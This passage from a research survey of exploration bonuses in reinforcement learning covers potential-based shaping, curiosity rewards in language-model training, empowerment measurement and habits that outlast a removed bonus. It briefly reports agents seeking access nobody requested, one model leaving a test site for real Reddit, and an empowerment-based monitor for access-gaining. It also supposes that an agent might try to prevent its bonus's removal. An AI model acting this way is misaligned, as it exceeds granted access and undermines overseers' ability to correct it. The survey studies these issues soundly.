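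Zhang and colleagues gave that agent their own bonus, which rewards steps that sharply change which places the agent can expect to visit next, such as a step through a doorway. In a harder maze with narrow exits, scheduling worked in all three runs with this bonus but did not help the curiosity module or distillation. Until the agent first finds the goal, its task policy has nothing to learn from and moves randomly, which takes up half the agent's time. This random movement can be useful just after the exploration policy has reached a doorway, but is probably wasted elsewhere. None of the more sophisticated schedulers that Zhang and colleagues tried was consistently better than a random one.

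### Bonuses that cancel out

Potential-based shaping, introduced by Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell in 1999, keeps a single policy and changes the form of the bonus. In *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation*, Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues (2024) describe how earlier attempts to reward progress had failed. An agent learning to ride a bicycle, rewarded for moving towards a goal, rode in small circles and never reached it. A football-playing robot rewarded for touching the ball stood beside it and vibrated.

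The designer assigns each state s a number Φ(s), its potential, which says how desirable the state is. The bonus for moving from s to s' is

$$F = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Over three steps, the discounted bonuses add up to

$$[\gamma\Phi(s_1) - \Phi(s_0)] + \gamma[\gamma\Phi(s_2) - \Phi(s_1)] + \gamma^2[\gamma\Phi(s_3) - \Phi(s_2)]$$

The terms γΦ(s₁) and γ²Φ(s₂) each appear once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. They cancel, and only γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀) remains. For N steps, the total is

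$$\gamma^N \Phi(s_N) - \Phi(s_0)$$

The agent's actions cannot change Φ(s₀), the potential of its starting state. In an endless task, the other term goes to zero as long as the potential is bounded. In an episodic task, the designer has to set the potential to zero at the end of each episode, because otherwise the agent could collect extra bonus by finishing in a state with a high potential. Every policy then gets the same total bonus from a given start, so the bonus cannot change which policy is best. With γ = 1, the cyclist would lose as much bonus riding away from the goal in each circle as it gained riding toward it.

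The same method stops the agent from hoarding options in the hall with eight one-way doors. Suppose the designer uses β times the hall's empowerment of 3.17 bits as a potential, instead of adding it to the reward at every step. Leaving then reduces the agent's reward by 3.17β once. Staying reduces it by (1 − γ) × 3.17β at every step, which also adds up to a discounted total of 3.17β if the agent stays forever. The two choices therefore carry the same total bonus, and any positive task reward is enough to make the agent leave.

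The original proof requires the potential to depend only on the state, which rules out most novelty bonuses because they change as the agent learns. Forbes, Gupta and colleagues (2024) extended the idea to cover them in *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation*. Their method adds the bonus as usual until the last step of the episode, then subtracts everything it has added. It scales each deduction to account for discounting, so at γ = 0.99 a bonus of 0.1 given 50 steps before the last one leads to a deduction of 0.165 at the end. In the wandering example without discounting, the direct route now earns 1 and wandering until time runs out earns 0, whatever the value of b.

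The proof assumes that later actions cannot change the bonus for an earlier step. Forbes and colleagues say this assumption excludes empowerment. It does exclude versions computed from what the agent goes on to do, but the exact empowerment score depends only on the state and on hypothetical actions, so it appears to meet the condition.

The large penalty at the end causes a practical problem. The agent may learn that the places it reaches late in an episode are bad, when those are often the places it most needs to explore. Forbes and colleagues therefore also tested a centred version, which first subtracts the average bonus so that typical steps pay about zero. They compared the methods in a small grid where the agent has to fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal within 640 steps. The bonus was a weight divided by the number of visits to a position in the current episode. The table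 gives the average length of an episode after training:

| Bonus weight and discount factor | No bonus | Ordinary bonus | Cancelling bonus | Cancelling bonus, centred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 and 0.99 | 35.9 | 37.3 | 37.1 | 36.4 |
| 0.02 and 0.995 | Not solved | 60.5 | Not solved | 51.8 |
| 0.025 and 0.995 | Not solved | 62.0 | Not solved | 51.2 |

Agents with the ordinary bonus reached the goal but took up to a fifth longer than those with the centred version, much as the wandering example predicts. At the largest weight, agents with the centred version learned the task in 1.26 million training steps, compared with 6.07 million for the ordinary bonus. At the smallest weight, agents learned slightly faster with the ordinary bonus. Forbes and colleagues suggest that an agent in an easy environment can learn that the bonuses cancel before it has solved the task, and then stop following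 them too early. In a longer task beside a cliff, no method produced a stable policy in the time allowed.

### Paying for what the agent has learned

Subtracting the whole bonus at the end of an episode treats exploration as if its value disappeared when the episode ended. Lidayan, Dennis and Russell (2024), in *BAMDP Shaping*, object that an agent keeps what it has learned. Their framework is the Bayes-adaptive Markov decision process, or BAMDP, in which the state includes everything the agent has observed so far. A potential can then measure knowledge as well as position. The bonus has the same form as before, with the agent's history h in place of the state:

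$$F = \gamma\,\Phi(h_t) - \Phi(h_{t-1})$$

Lidayan and colleagues prove that a bonus of this form never changes which learning algorithm is best, and that no other form guarantees this in every environment. The result applies to meta-learning, in which one program trains another to learn. In their test, the trained agent had ten pulls on two levers, one that gave a reward 10 per cent of the time and one that did so 90 per cent of the time. A direct bonus for pulling the first lever that had given a reward made the agent stick with that lever even if it was the worse one. When they used the count of those pulls as a potential instead, training was faster and still reached the best strategy.

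For an ordinary agent that learns a single task, the guarantee also requires that the potential never fall during training and that it have an upper limit. The bonuses in an episode again cancel except for the potential at its end. A potential that only rises towards a limit must eventually almost stop rising, after which it can favour one policy over another by only a tiny amount. For any margin ε, there is therefore some training step after which the best policy for the combined reward earns within ε of the highest possible task return.

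One of their examples has 100 levers, only one of which gives a reward, and the potential is the number of levers tried. At γ = 0.9, an agent that has tried k levers gets a bonus of −0.1k for repeating one and 0.9 − 0.1k for trying a new one, so the bonus favours a new lever by 0.9 on that step. Once the agent has tried all 100, every pull gets the same bonus of −10, which no longer affects its choice. Agents with this bonus tried more levers than those without it and still settled on the rewarding one. Agents with an ordinary bonus for varied behaviour kept switching between the rewarding lever and the others.

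In *Mountain Car*, a standard task in which a car must rock back and forth to get out of a valley, an agent given a direct bonus for distance from the bottom learned to avoid the goal, because reaching it ended the bonuses. Using the current distance as a potential prevented this but did not speed up learning, perhaps because the car lost its bonus whenever it rolled back. Using a smoothed record of the greatest distance so far solved both problems.

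Many existing bonuses would need redesigning to fit the theorem. Prediction error can rise again when the agent meets something new, so it breaks the rule that the potential must never fall. Lidayan and colleagues suggest splitting the curiosity bonus into two potentials. One measures how unfamiliar a state is to a fixed model, and the other measures the best accuracy the learning model has reached on a fixed set of examples. An agent could not keep raising that accuracy by watching a noisy television.

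### What the guarantees leave open

The shaping theorems describe optimal policies, which a neural network may never find. Lidayan and colleagues show that the distortion eventually becomes negligible, but not that this happens before a given training run ends. EIPO lacks even this guarantee because it compares the agent with another policy that is still learning.

The theorems also guarantee little about what the agent does while it learns. An agent that could work out the full consequences of a cancelling bonus from the start would ignore it, and the bonus would be useless for exploration. The method works because the agent learns about the immediate bonus sooner than about the later subtraction, a delay that Forbes and colleagues count as an advantage. For a time, the agent therefore seeks novelty much as it would with an ordinary bonus. In a simulator this wastes only training time, but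 if a robot tries something dangerous, any damage is done before the program subtracts the bonus.

Even an optimal task policy can include exploration that doesn't reduce the task reward. Without discounting, an agent in the first example earns a task reward of 1 whether it reaches the goal at step 10 or at step 100. The two routes are equally good under potential-based shaping and for a task policy trained separately. EIPO would select the slow route, because that route satisfies the constraint and collects more bonus. At γ = 0.99, the task reward is worth 0.91 on the direct route and 0.37 on the slow one, so all three methods would favour the direct route. A penalty of 0.001 per step in the task reward would have the same effect without discounting, but the designer would have to know beforehand that wandering is undesirable.

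## Do curiosity and empowerment terms give language models drives?

Developers also use reinforcement learning to train language models, and some researchers have added curiosity bonuses to that training. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes how the parts of reinforcement learning correspond to text generation. The state is the prompt plus the text written so far, an action is the next token (a word or part of a word), and an episode is one complete response. The reward is usually zero until the response ends. For a maths problem, a program then compares the final answer with the correct one.

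### Why checkable answers narrow a model

A common algorithm for this kind of training is group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO. The model writes several answers to the same problem, and the program scores each one relative to the group:

$$\text{advantage} = \frac{\text{reward} - \text{group mean}}{\text{group standard deviation}}$$

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If two of eight answers are correct, each correct answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong answer has an advantage of −0.58.

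The score doesn't depend on how the model solves a problem. If a model solves a problem by algebra in six of ten attempts and by geometry in one, training strengthens algebra six times as often, so geometry may gradually disappear from the model's answers. Hu, Jia and colleagues (2026) add in *ExTra* that GRPO gets no training signal from a group of answers that are all correct or all wrong, because all the advantages are then zero.

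The narrowing shows up when a model gets many attempts at each problem. In *Count Counts*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to write database queries and tested it on Spider, a set of questions from outside the training data. GRPO raised the accuracy of the model's single most likely answer from 69.0 to 74.7 per cent, but the share of questions it solved at least once in 16 attempts fell from 94.6 to 82.9 per cent. When they extended GRPO training on maths problems from 120 to 260 steps, average accuracy rose slightly, from 40.5 to 41.0 per cent, while the share of problems solved at least once in many attempts fell from 65.8 to 61.6 per cent.

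### What counts as new in a text

A designer who wants to reward variety must first decide what should vary. The simplest choice is the next token, and an entropy bonus rewards the model for spreading its probability over many possible tokens. *CDE* (Dai, Song and colleagues, 2025) points out that this bonus is the same whichever token the model then picks, so it cannot distinguish a confident mistake from a lucky discovery.

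Counting states doesn't work either, because the state includes all the text so far. Once two answers differ by a single token, they never share a state again. Dai and colleagues tried counting whole answers instead. They turned each answer into a list of numbers meant to capture its content, sorted these lists into cells and counted the answers in each cell. Most answers landed in the same cell or neighbouring ones, so the counts were little help in identifying unusual answers.

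Hu and colleagues measure how similar an answer is to earlier answers to the same problem, rather than using cells. Only correct answers receive a bonus, which is 1 minus the highest similarity. On six maths benchmarks, this reward raised a 1.7-billion-parameter model's average accuracy from 47.1 to 51.1 per cent, and the share of problems it solved at least once in 16 attempts from 66.4 to 70.6 per cent.

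A model that uses tools or moves through a simulated world also receives observations from its environment. Novelty can then mean an observation the model has not yet received, which is much closer to its meaning in the game experiments.

### Rewarding improbable answers

Dai and colleagues' method, Curiosity-Driven Exploration, rewards a model for answers that it considered improbable itself. For an answer o of T tokens to a question q, the bonus is

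$$B = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi(o_t \mid o_{<t}, q)$$

where π is the probability the model gave to each token it wrote. If every token had a probability of 0.9, B is 0.11. If every token had a probability of 0.5, B is 0.69.

This bonus has its own version of the noisy-TV problem. The model's token choices fully determine the text, so the randomness comes from the model itself. If the model picked each token at random from 1,000 equally likely ones, the bonus B would be 6.9, and it would not fall however often the model wrote such nonsense. A wrong answer with a task reward of −1 would then earn 5.9 in total, far more than an ordinary correct answer.

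Dai and colleagues prevent this with a cap. The combined reward is

$$r + \omega \min\left(\frac{|r|}{\kappa},\ \alpha B\right)$$

where r is the task reward, ω is a weight that changes during training, and the settings are κ = 3 and α = 1. With a task reward of 1 or −1 and ω = 1, a correct answer earns at most 1.33 and a wrong one at most −0.67. The bonus reaches its cap once the typical token probability falls below about 72 per cent, so even stranger text earns nothing extra.

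The bonus favours the correct answers the model found least likely and leaves the largest penalty on the wrong answers it was most confident about. Under plain GRPO, correct and wrong answers gradually became equally probable to the model, so its confidence no longer indicated whether it was right. With the bonus, the difference in probability lasted throughout training.

However, the cap does little when all the answers in a group are correct. GRPO divides by the spread of rewards within the group, and in this case that spread comes entirely from the bonus. Suppose seven correct answers each earn a bonus of 0.1 and one earns 0.3. The unusual answer then has an advantage of 2.65, and it would have almost the same advantage if all the bonuses were ten times smaller. Lowering ω therefore has little effect in such groups until it reaches zero. Hu and colleagues add their novelty reward after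 this division, because adding it earlier distorts the contribution of the task reward.

This may help explain why the schedule for ω mattered so much. Dai and colleagues trained a model with 4 billion parameters for 300 steps and tested it on four sets of maths problems, including the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME):

| Schedule for the bonus | Average accuracy | AIME 2024 problems solved in 16 attempts |
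|---|---|---|
| No bonus | 48.2 | 41.9 |
| Constant weight | 48.2 | 39.0 |
| Linear decline | 48.7 | 40.4 |
| Cosine-shaped decline | 49.7 | 44.9 |
| Full weight, then abrupt removal | 50.6 | 48.5 |

A constant bonus did not improve average accuracy and slightly reduced the breadth of the model's solutions. The model's uncertainty about its next token also kept fluctuating instead of settling. The table has no error ranges, and the AIME has only 30 problems, so the exact ranking of the schedules is uncertain. Dai and colleagues tested different schedules but did not publish a run without the cap.

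Dai and colleagues also tried a bonus based on disagreement with PPO, an older training algorithm. PPO uses a critic, a network that estimates the reward an unfinished answer will receive. They gave the critic several outputs, or heads, and used the standard deviation of the heads' estimates as the bonus, much as other programs reward disagreement between models. The program scales the bonus and adds it to the token's advantage, again capping it at one third of the advantage's size.

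With 16 heads, average accuracy rose from 46.5 to 48.6. Dai and colleagues did not reduce the bonus's weight during training, but the bonus shrank as the heads learned and disagreed less. They prove that, under simplifying assumptions, such disagreement behaves like a count-based bonus. The proof relies on each head learning from a different random part of the data. In their four-head version, every head learned from all the data, so the theorem cannot explain why accuracy still rose to 48.5.

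### Counting within a budget

*Count Counts* uses pseudo-counts, which it estimates with the coin-flip method that Lobel and colleagues developed for games. A second copy of the language model reads each answer, and a small added network estimates 1/N for every token position, where N is roughly how often similar text has appeared. To calculate an answer's novelty, the program adds these estimates, divides the sum by the answer's length in tokens, and takes the square root. For example, if an answer has 1,000 tokens and the sum includes 100 of them, each with an estimate of 0.5, its novelty is √(50/1,000), or about 0.22.

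The program leaves out most tokens on purpose. Zhang and colleagues apply three filters:

- On maths problems, the program keeps only the 30 per cent of tokens in each answer with the highest estimates.
- It drops isolated tokens and keeps runs of neighbouring ones.
- It removes text that is irrelevant to the task, such as repetition, rare characters, or computer code that the model has no means of running.

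The program then compares each answer's novelty with that of the others in its group. An answer of below-average novelty gets no bonus. For the rest, E is the number of standard deviations above the group average, and the new advantage is

$$A_{\text{new}} = \min\left(A + \gamma E,\ A + \alpha |A|\right)$$

where A is the ordinary advantage, α is 0.5 and γ is the weight of the bonus. Take the group with two correct answers out of eight, and set γ to 0.4. A correct answer with E = 1.5 goes from 1.73 to 2.33. A wrong answer with the same novelty would go from −0.58 to just above zero, but the cap stops it at −0.29, so training still makes it less likely. If all the answers in a group are correct, A is zero and so is the cap. This closes the gap in Dai and colleagues' method, but it also means that the bonus cannot encourage variety on problems the model always solves.

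Zhang and colleagues tested the method on a maths model with 7 billion parameters. It raised average accuracy from 40.5 per cent with GRPO alone to 42.2, and the share of problems solved at least once in many attempts from 65.8 per cent to 67.4. Both figures also improved with DAPO, a refined version of GRPO. On Spider, the bonus raised the share of questions solved within 16 attempts from 82.9 to 85.6 per cent, which recovered less than a quarter of what GRPO had lost.

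Without the filter for irrelevant text, accuracy fell to 38.9 and the share of problems solved to 63.8, both worse than with no bonus. The counter rated code as highly novel, so the bonus rewarded the model for writing programs it couldn't run. Adding a separate bonus to each token, instead of one to the whole answer, also did worse than plain GRPO.

This bonus does not fade as text becomes familiar, although a lifetime count should. If every answer in a group becomes twice as familiar, all their novelty scores shrink by the same proportion, and E stays the same. The fading has to come from γ, which rises for 10 steps and then declines towards a tenth of its maximum at step 200. The GRPO runs on maths problems stopped at step 120, when γ was still at about 44 per cent of its maximum. The bonus was therefore still active when training ended, whereas Dai and colleagues' best model had already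 trained for a time without one.

Neither group tested whether its trained model had become more inclined to explore in general. Both measured accuracy and how many problems the model could solve in repeated attempts. A higher score on repeated attempts could mean that the model varies its methods more or that it has become better at maths. Zhang and colleagues report that their model's solutions became shorter and more focused, which would be surprising if it had learned to search for its own sake. A more direct test would be to give the model a problem it has already solved and see whether it keeps looking for other solutions without being asked.

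### Agents that act over many turns

Dupty, Guo and colleagues (2026) measured exploration in a trained model in *Productive State-Space Exploration for Multi-turn RL in LLM Agents*. They worked mainly with ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks such as finding a knife, cleaning it and putting it away. Agents trained in ALFWorld often get stuck, for instance by repeating an impossible action until they run out of steps.

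Their remedy is to subtract one fortieth of the reward for success each time the agent receives an observation it has already received in the same episode, so 20 repeats cancel half the reward. A positive novelty bonus can let an agent score higher by wandering before it finishes. With the penalty, an agent that goes straight to the goal without repeating an observation already gets the best possible score.

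To isolate the effect, Dupty and colleagues trained two agents with identical settings except for the penalty. After 100 training steps, they tested both in 128 episodes set in rooms that neither had met before:

| Measure in unfamiliar rooms | Trained without penalty | Trained with penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Steps that repeated an observation | 61.8% | 36.6% |
| Different places visited per episode | 4.87 | 6.88 |
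| Episodes in which the agent found the target object | 64.8% | 85.9% |
| Impossible actions after the first, per episode | 10.12 | 5.09 |

This is good evidence that training left broader exploration in the weights, since the policy doesn't receive the penalty as an input. But the exploration was also useful for the task. A fully trained agent finished its episodes in 22 steps on average, compared with 32 for an agent trained with GiGPO, a rival method. When the first agent failed, it kept reaching new states until it ran out of steps, while the GiGPO agent mostly repeated itself. An episode ends when the agent completes the task, so the experiment could not show whether the agent would have kept exploring afterwards. The model was also small, at 1.5 billion parameters, and larger ones may get stuck less often.

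### Is this curiosity?

Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling Is Not Curiosity*, argue that researchers use the word too freely for language models. A deployed model has fixed weights. It can try different actions and take in the results as text, but it still applies the same function to that text. They call this exploring by chance, and they propose five commitments that a curious agent should meet:

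1. It predicts how its environment will respond to its actions, and not merely what it will write itself.
2. Those predictions improve during the episode because of what it observes.
3. It chooses actions partly because it expects to learn from them.
4. It keeps what it has learned after the original observations have left its context window, the text it can process at once.
5. In open-ended work, it also decides for itself what to investigate.

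The first four are enough for an agent that investigates a question someone else has set. Amayuelas and colleagues consider them achievable and give WorldLLM as an example. WorldLLM keeps written hypotheses about its environment, revises them after each result, and seeks out experiences that its hypotheses predict badly.

They reject Dai and colleagues' improbability bonus by name because it depends only on the model's own output. The same objection applies to *Count Counts*, whose counter learns which kinds of text have appeared but not whether they led to correct answers. The bonus for disagreement among critics comes closer to meeting the objection, because the critic predicts the result of the answer-checking program, which is outside the model. But the critic learns between episodes and plays no part in how the finished model chooses its words. Dupty and colleagues' penalty uses outside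 observations, but it only checks whether they are repeats and predicts nothing.

*Sampling Is Not Curiosity* considers three alternative views. The first is that a model already learns within an episode, since its predictions improve as it takes in more text. Amayuelas and colleagues accept that this could meet the first two commitments, but reply that the model does not choose its actions in order to improve those predictions, and that the improvement is lost when the text leaves the context window. The second is that agents with tools already investigate their environment. The paper's reply is that interaction is necessary for curiosity but not sufficient, because an agent can find useful information and then ignore it. The third is that reinforcement learning changes the weights. It does, but usually in training, so it cannot help a deployed agent learn from what it has just observed.

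The reply about learning within an episode is the least secure. Training could teach a model to choose informative actions when information helps with the task, even if no separate part of the program estimates how much the model will learn. Amayuelas and colleagues allow for hidden mechanisms of this kind and claim only that nobody has demonstrated curiosity in such systems. Their definition of curiosity is also narrower than common usage. It would exclude the count-based agents that explored *Montezuma's Revenge* as well, because a visit count is not a prediction.

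A habit of seeking things out may not make a model curious. One proposed test offers an agent two actions of similar value for the task and checks whether it prefers the more informative one, and whether that preference disappears when the researcher turns off the curiosity signal. Dupty and colleagues' agent has no such signal after training. If it still preferred new observations, it would fail the test because the preference had become a fixed habit.

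### Measuring a language model's empowerment

Researchers have mostly used empowerment to measure language-model agents, not to reward them. Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2026), in *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, developed a method called EELMA for this purpose. It estimates what they call effective empowerment, which is the information that the agent's actual choices carry about its future:

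$$\mathcal{E}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{s_t}\left[I(a_t; s_* \mid s_t)\right]$$

Here s* is the state reached a random number of steps after the agent takes action a_t in state s_t. Unlike classic empowerment, this measure is zero for an agent that always makes the same choice.

EELMA converts text records of what the agent observed and did into lists of numbers, then trains networks to tell the observation that actually came later from unrelated ones. One score uses the current observation and the action, and another uses the observation alone. The difference between them estimates how much information the action gives about the future. If a web page has a 50 per cent chance of appearing after a particular click and a 12.5 per cent chance on average, that click contributes log₂(0.5/0.125), or 2 bits, when the page appears.

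Converting the text this way lets the program treat "the agent is at (1,2)" and "located at x=1, y=2" as the same situation. Song and colleagues could calculate the correct values for simple grid worlds and the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, and the estimates had a rank correlation of 0.80 to 0.94 with those values.

Effective empowerment often rose and fell with success at the task. When Song and colleagues stopped instructing the model to reason step by step, its empowerment in the grid world fell from 0.19 bits to 0.01, and its reward fell too. In WebArena, a set of realistic websites for testing agents, empowerment and reward had a rank correlation of 0.83 to 0.94 in three of the four areas. The fourth, online shopping, showed no clear relationship, perhaps because the agents had trouble reasoning about prices rather than navigating the site.

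Other exceptions show that the measure doesn't account for whether a model's actions help with its task. One model had high empowerment on a simulated copy of Reddit partly because it left the test site for the real one in 40 per cent of its attempts. In a customer-service test that all the models nearly always failed, the smaller ones had higher empowerment because they made up invalid commands and received many different error messages.

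Song and colleagues also tested the measure as a safety monitor. An agent had to find a username and password on a hidden page before it could manage an online shop. GPT-4o succeeded in 137 of 182 attempts. Typing valid login details had an average empowerment of 0.268 bits, compared with −0.094 for invalid ones. (Negative values come from errors in the approximation.) A monitor could therefore flag when an agent gains wide access, even if no one had listed the dangerous actions in advance.

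EELMA measures how much influence an agent has, regardless of why the agent acquired it, so a high score is not evidence of power-seeking. The agent in this test needed to log in to do its job, and an intruder with the same password would get a similar score. An agent that kept trying wrong passwords would be seeking access, but its score would stay low because it never gained any. Agents are also not rewarded for their scores, so the measurement cannot create a drive. Song and colleagues warn that optimising an agent for empowerment could encourage unsafe exploration, and they recommend using the measure alongside explicit safety checks.

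*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) used the user's empowerment, rather than the model's, as a training objective, applied at the level of single tokens. Such an objective might lead a coding assistant to fill in the predictable parts of a program and stop where the programmer has a real choice. This rewards the assistant for leaving decisions to the user, though the earlier objections about people who want to use up their options would still apply.

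### What developers have disclosed

None of this work documents a curiosity or empowerment bonus in the training of a frontier model. Researchers at the Chinese technology company Tencent worked on both *Curiosity-Driven Exploration* and *Count Counts*, but those experiments used openly available models with at most 8 billion parameters. Yang and colleagues say that PPO and GRPO dominate current training, and neither includes a novelty bonus unless a designer adds one. A developer could add one without announcing it, so the lack of disclosure does not rule out that a frontier model has been trained with such a bonus.

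In several incidents in 2026, AI agents persistently sought information or access that nobody had asked them to get. These incidents are not evidence about curiosity or empowerment bonuses unless there is documentation that the agents were trained with them. Task reward alone can teach an agent to search persistently if searching often led to success in training.

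## What remains in a trained agent once the bonus is removed?

Removing a bonus can take a single line of code, but the effect depends on what the designer does with the agent afterwards, and may also depend on whether the agent anticipates the removal. The household robot described earlier learned from a novelty bonus to open every cupboard it passes. Its designer might set β to zero and then either keep training it to tidy the kitchen or stop all training and sell it as it is. The robot might also be capable enough to realise in advance that she is going to remove the bonus.

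A habit the agent learned from the bonus stays if its weights are frozen, though further training without the bonus may gradually erase it. An agent that foresees the bonus's removal might try to prevent it, but only if it values what it would lose.

### Why deletion leaves the weights alone

Deleting the bonus does not undo past weight updates, and further training weakens the habit mainly when the habit costs task reward. To see how quickly, suppose the robot opens a cupboard with probability p, which the program computes from a stored preference z as p = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). A policy-gradient method adjusts the weights in the direction that increases expected reward. On average, each update changes z by

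$$\text{learning rate} \times p\,(1-p)\,(r_{\text{open}} - r_{\text{pass}})$$

where the two rewards are what the robot earns by opening the cupboard and by passing it.

After the deletion, the two rewards differ only by the task reward that the robot loses when it opens the cupboard. With a learning rate of 1, the number of updates before the robot opens only half the cupboards is roughly:

| Cupboards opened at deletion | Task reward lost per cupboard | Updates needed |
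|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.1 | 250 |
| 95% | 0.01 | 2,500 |
| 95% | 0 | Never gets there |
| 99% | 0.1 | 1,080 |
| 99% | 0.01 | 10,800 |

The stronger habit lasts longer because a robot that opens 99 per cent of cupboards hardly ever skips one, so it has few chances to learn that skipping is better.

Agents such as DQN instead store an estimate of each action's value, and that estimate includes the old bonus. Suppose the robot's estimates are 0.5 for opening a cupboard and 0 for passing, and each opening moves its estimate a tenth of the way towards the reward that follows. If the reward for opening is now −0.01, the estimate drops below zero after 38 openings and the robot stops. If the reward is 0, the estimate shrinks towards zero without ever reaching it, so a robot that always takes the action with the highest estimate keeps opening cupboards.

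In practice, a habit can drift even if it doesn't reduce the reward. Many training programs reward varied choices or shrink all the weights slightly at each update, and either can change the habit. The same weights also control many behaviours, so learning to stack plates could change how the robot behaves around cupboards.

### Over-commitment

A mild form of this problem occurs while the bonus is still in use. An agent that finds a new room earns a bonus there, and training makes it return. By the time it goes there reliably, the room may no longer be new. Shyam and colleagues, in *Model-Based Active Exploration* (2018), call this "over-commitment", because the agent then has to unlearn the habit of going there. Their method trains several models of the environment and uses them to estimate in advance which actions would lead to something new.

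*Exploratory State Representation Learning* (Merckling, Perrin-Gilbert and colleagues, 2022) addresses the problem by training two exploring policies side by side. At regular intervals, the program resets the weights of whichever policy has collected less bonus, so a policy stuck in places that no longer earn much bonus starts again.

Over-commitment shows that behaviour can outlast the reward that produced it, even in an agent that is still learning. But in over-commitment the agent still earns a bonus for reaching new places, which draws it away from the old ones. Deleting the bonus everywhere removes that attraction, so unlearning could take longer than in ordinary over-commitment, unless the task itself gives the agent a reason to leave.

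### Exploration carried to new places

Some designers want exploration to outlast its reward. Parisi, Dean and colleagues (2021), in *Interesting Object, Curious Agent*, trained agents on a bonus alone and then placed them, without further training, in environments they had never seen. Their method, C-BET, pays

$$b = \frac{1}{N(s') + N(c)}$$

where N(s') counts visits to the state the agent reaches and N(c) counts how often the agent has caused the same change in its surroundings. Picking up a key for the first time earns 1/(1 + 1), or 0.5. Stepping into an unvisited cell might earn 1/(1 + 999), or 0.001, because the agent makes that kind of move all the time.

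Without resets, this bonus would eventually fall to almost nothing, like other count-based bonuses. Parisi and colleagues point out that any policy is optimal when all rewards are zero, so an agent trained on a bonus alone could lose the exploration it had learned. They therefore reset the counts at random, on average at most once every 100 steps with a discount factor of 0.99, so the bonus was still substantial when training stopped.

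Each agent trained in three small grid worlds with doors, keys, balls and boxes, and was tested in ten, seven of which were new. Over 100 episodes in each world, the C-BET agent handled more objects and reached the goal more often than the other agents, and it had some success in all ten. An agent trained with an ordinary count-based bonus reached the goal mainly in worlds it had trained in. Agents trained with random network distillation, a next-state prediction error or a related bonus called RIDE did little better than random movement.

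A second test used realistic three-dimensional apartments. Each agent trained in one apartment and then, with its weights frozen, explored seven others. The C-BET agent visited more than twice as many places as any of its rivals. Several of those rivals often did worse than an agent moving at random.

This is good evidence that exploratory behavior can remain in frozen weights and work in unfamiliar surroundings, as it did with the frozen *Super Mario Bros.* policy. Parisi and colleagues attribute the failures to prediction models that learned the simple grid worlds so quickly that their bonuses disappeared before the policies could learn to explore. An agent may therefore retain little exploratory behavior if its bonus fades early.

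For new tasks, the program adds the frozen explorer's preferences to those of a new task network. Suppose the explorer has a 3-unit preference for picking up a key over walking on, which gives picking it up a probability of 95 per cent. If the task network learns a 5-unit preference for walking on, that probability falls to 12 per cent. If the task gives no reason to prefer either action, the probability stays at about 95 per cent. A designer can remove the explorer's influence by deleting its term from the sum, which she cannot do when one network has learned both exploration and the task. Parisi and colleagues also suggest gradually reducing the term when exploration conflicts with the task.

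The carried-over exploration was also fragile. On one large map, the C-BET agent sometimes reached the goal before task training began, but it never learned the task. Parisi and colleagues attribute this to the new task network, whose random initial preferences disrupted the explorer's.

The experiment does not settle what happens when a designer removes a bonus from an agent that has also learned a task. The agents received no task reward before the transfer, and the experiment had no comparison group that did the task equally well but had never received a bonus.

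### How task training can erode exploration

An exploring agent often needs to act differently in the same place, depending on what it remembers. At a junction, for example, it should turn left if it has already searched the right-hand corridor. *On the Structural Non-Preservation of Epistemic Behaviour under Policy Transformation* (Galozy, 2026) examines when further reward training weakens this dependence on memory.

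Galozy measures it by a distance d between the agent's action probabilities after two different experiences. The distance is 0 if the probabilities are the same and 2 if the agent never takes the same action in both cases. Suppose one situation is common in training and the other makes up only a small share, δ. Let k be the least strength with which reward in the common situation pushes the weights towards a smaller d, and let L be the greatest strength with which the rare situation can push back. The net push is then at least (1 − δ)k − δL, so training reduces d whenever

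$$\delta < \frac{k}{k+L}$$

With k = 1 and L = 9, this happens if the rare situation makes up less than 10 per cent of training. The condition requires k to be greater than zero. If the task does not favour a smaller d in the common situation, as with the cupboards that can be opened without penalty, the theorem does not predict erosion.

In the accompanying experiment, a signal told the agent which of two actions would later be correct. The agent then had to get through a distracting task before choosing between them with nothing on the screen to remind it. Galozy first trained agents with both signals equally common until d exceeded 1.90, and then made one signal more common. The averages over ten runs were:

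| Share of the common signal | Distance d after further training |
|---|---|
| 60% | 1.94 |
| 90% | 1.85 |
| 95% | 1.74 |
| 98% | 1.37 |

Reward under the common signal stayed close to its maximum, so a designer who watched only the average reward could easily miss the change. A larger network did not prevent the change. At a 98 per cent share, d ended at 1.35 with 32 memory units and 1.27 with 128.

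The imbalance between the signals was probably the main cause of the decline. The training program also shrank the weights slightly at each update, which could have lowered d, but it did the same in the runs with a 60 per cent share, where d stayed high.

Much of the agent's dependence on memory remained even at 98 per cent. A distance of 1.37 could mean that the agent takes an action 99 per cent of the time after one signal and about 30 per cent after the other. But the agent was still rewarded for remembering the rare signal, whereas removing a bonus may leave some exploration with no reward at all. The experiment did not involve a novelty bonus. Galozy offers the theorem only as one possible explanation for the decline in exploration and does not claim that the decline is inevitable.

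### What the memory holds

A bonus could also have a lasting effect by teaching an agent to remember more about its surroundings. Malegaonkar, Patil and Christensen (2026), in *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory*, looked for this effect in MysteryPath, a game in which the agent has to follow an invisible path to a goal. A wrong step sends the agent back to the start, but the path stays the same for the rest of the episode, so remembering earlier mistakes helps.

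An episodic novelty bonus raised the success rate of one type of memory network from 17 to 62 per cent. The researchers then trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to predict from the network's memory whether a neighbouring tile was on the path. Although the bonus greatly improved the agent's behaviour, it changed the probe's score by only 0.016 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

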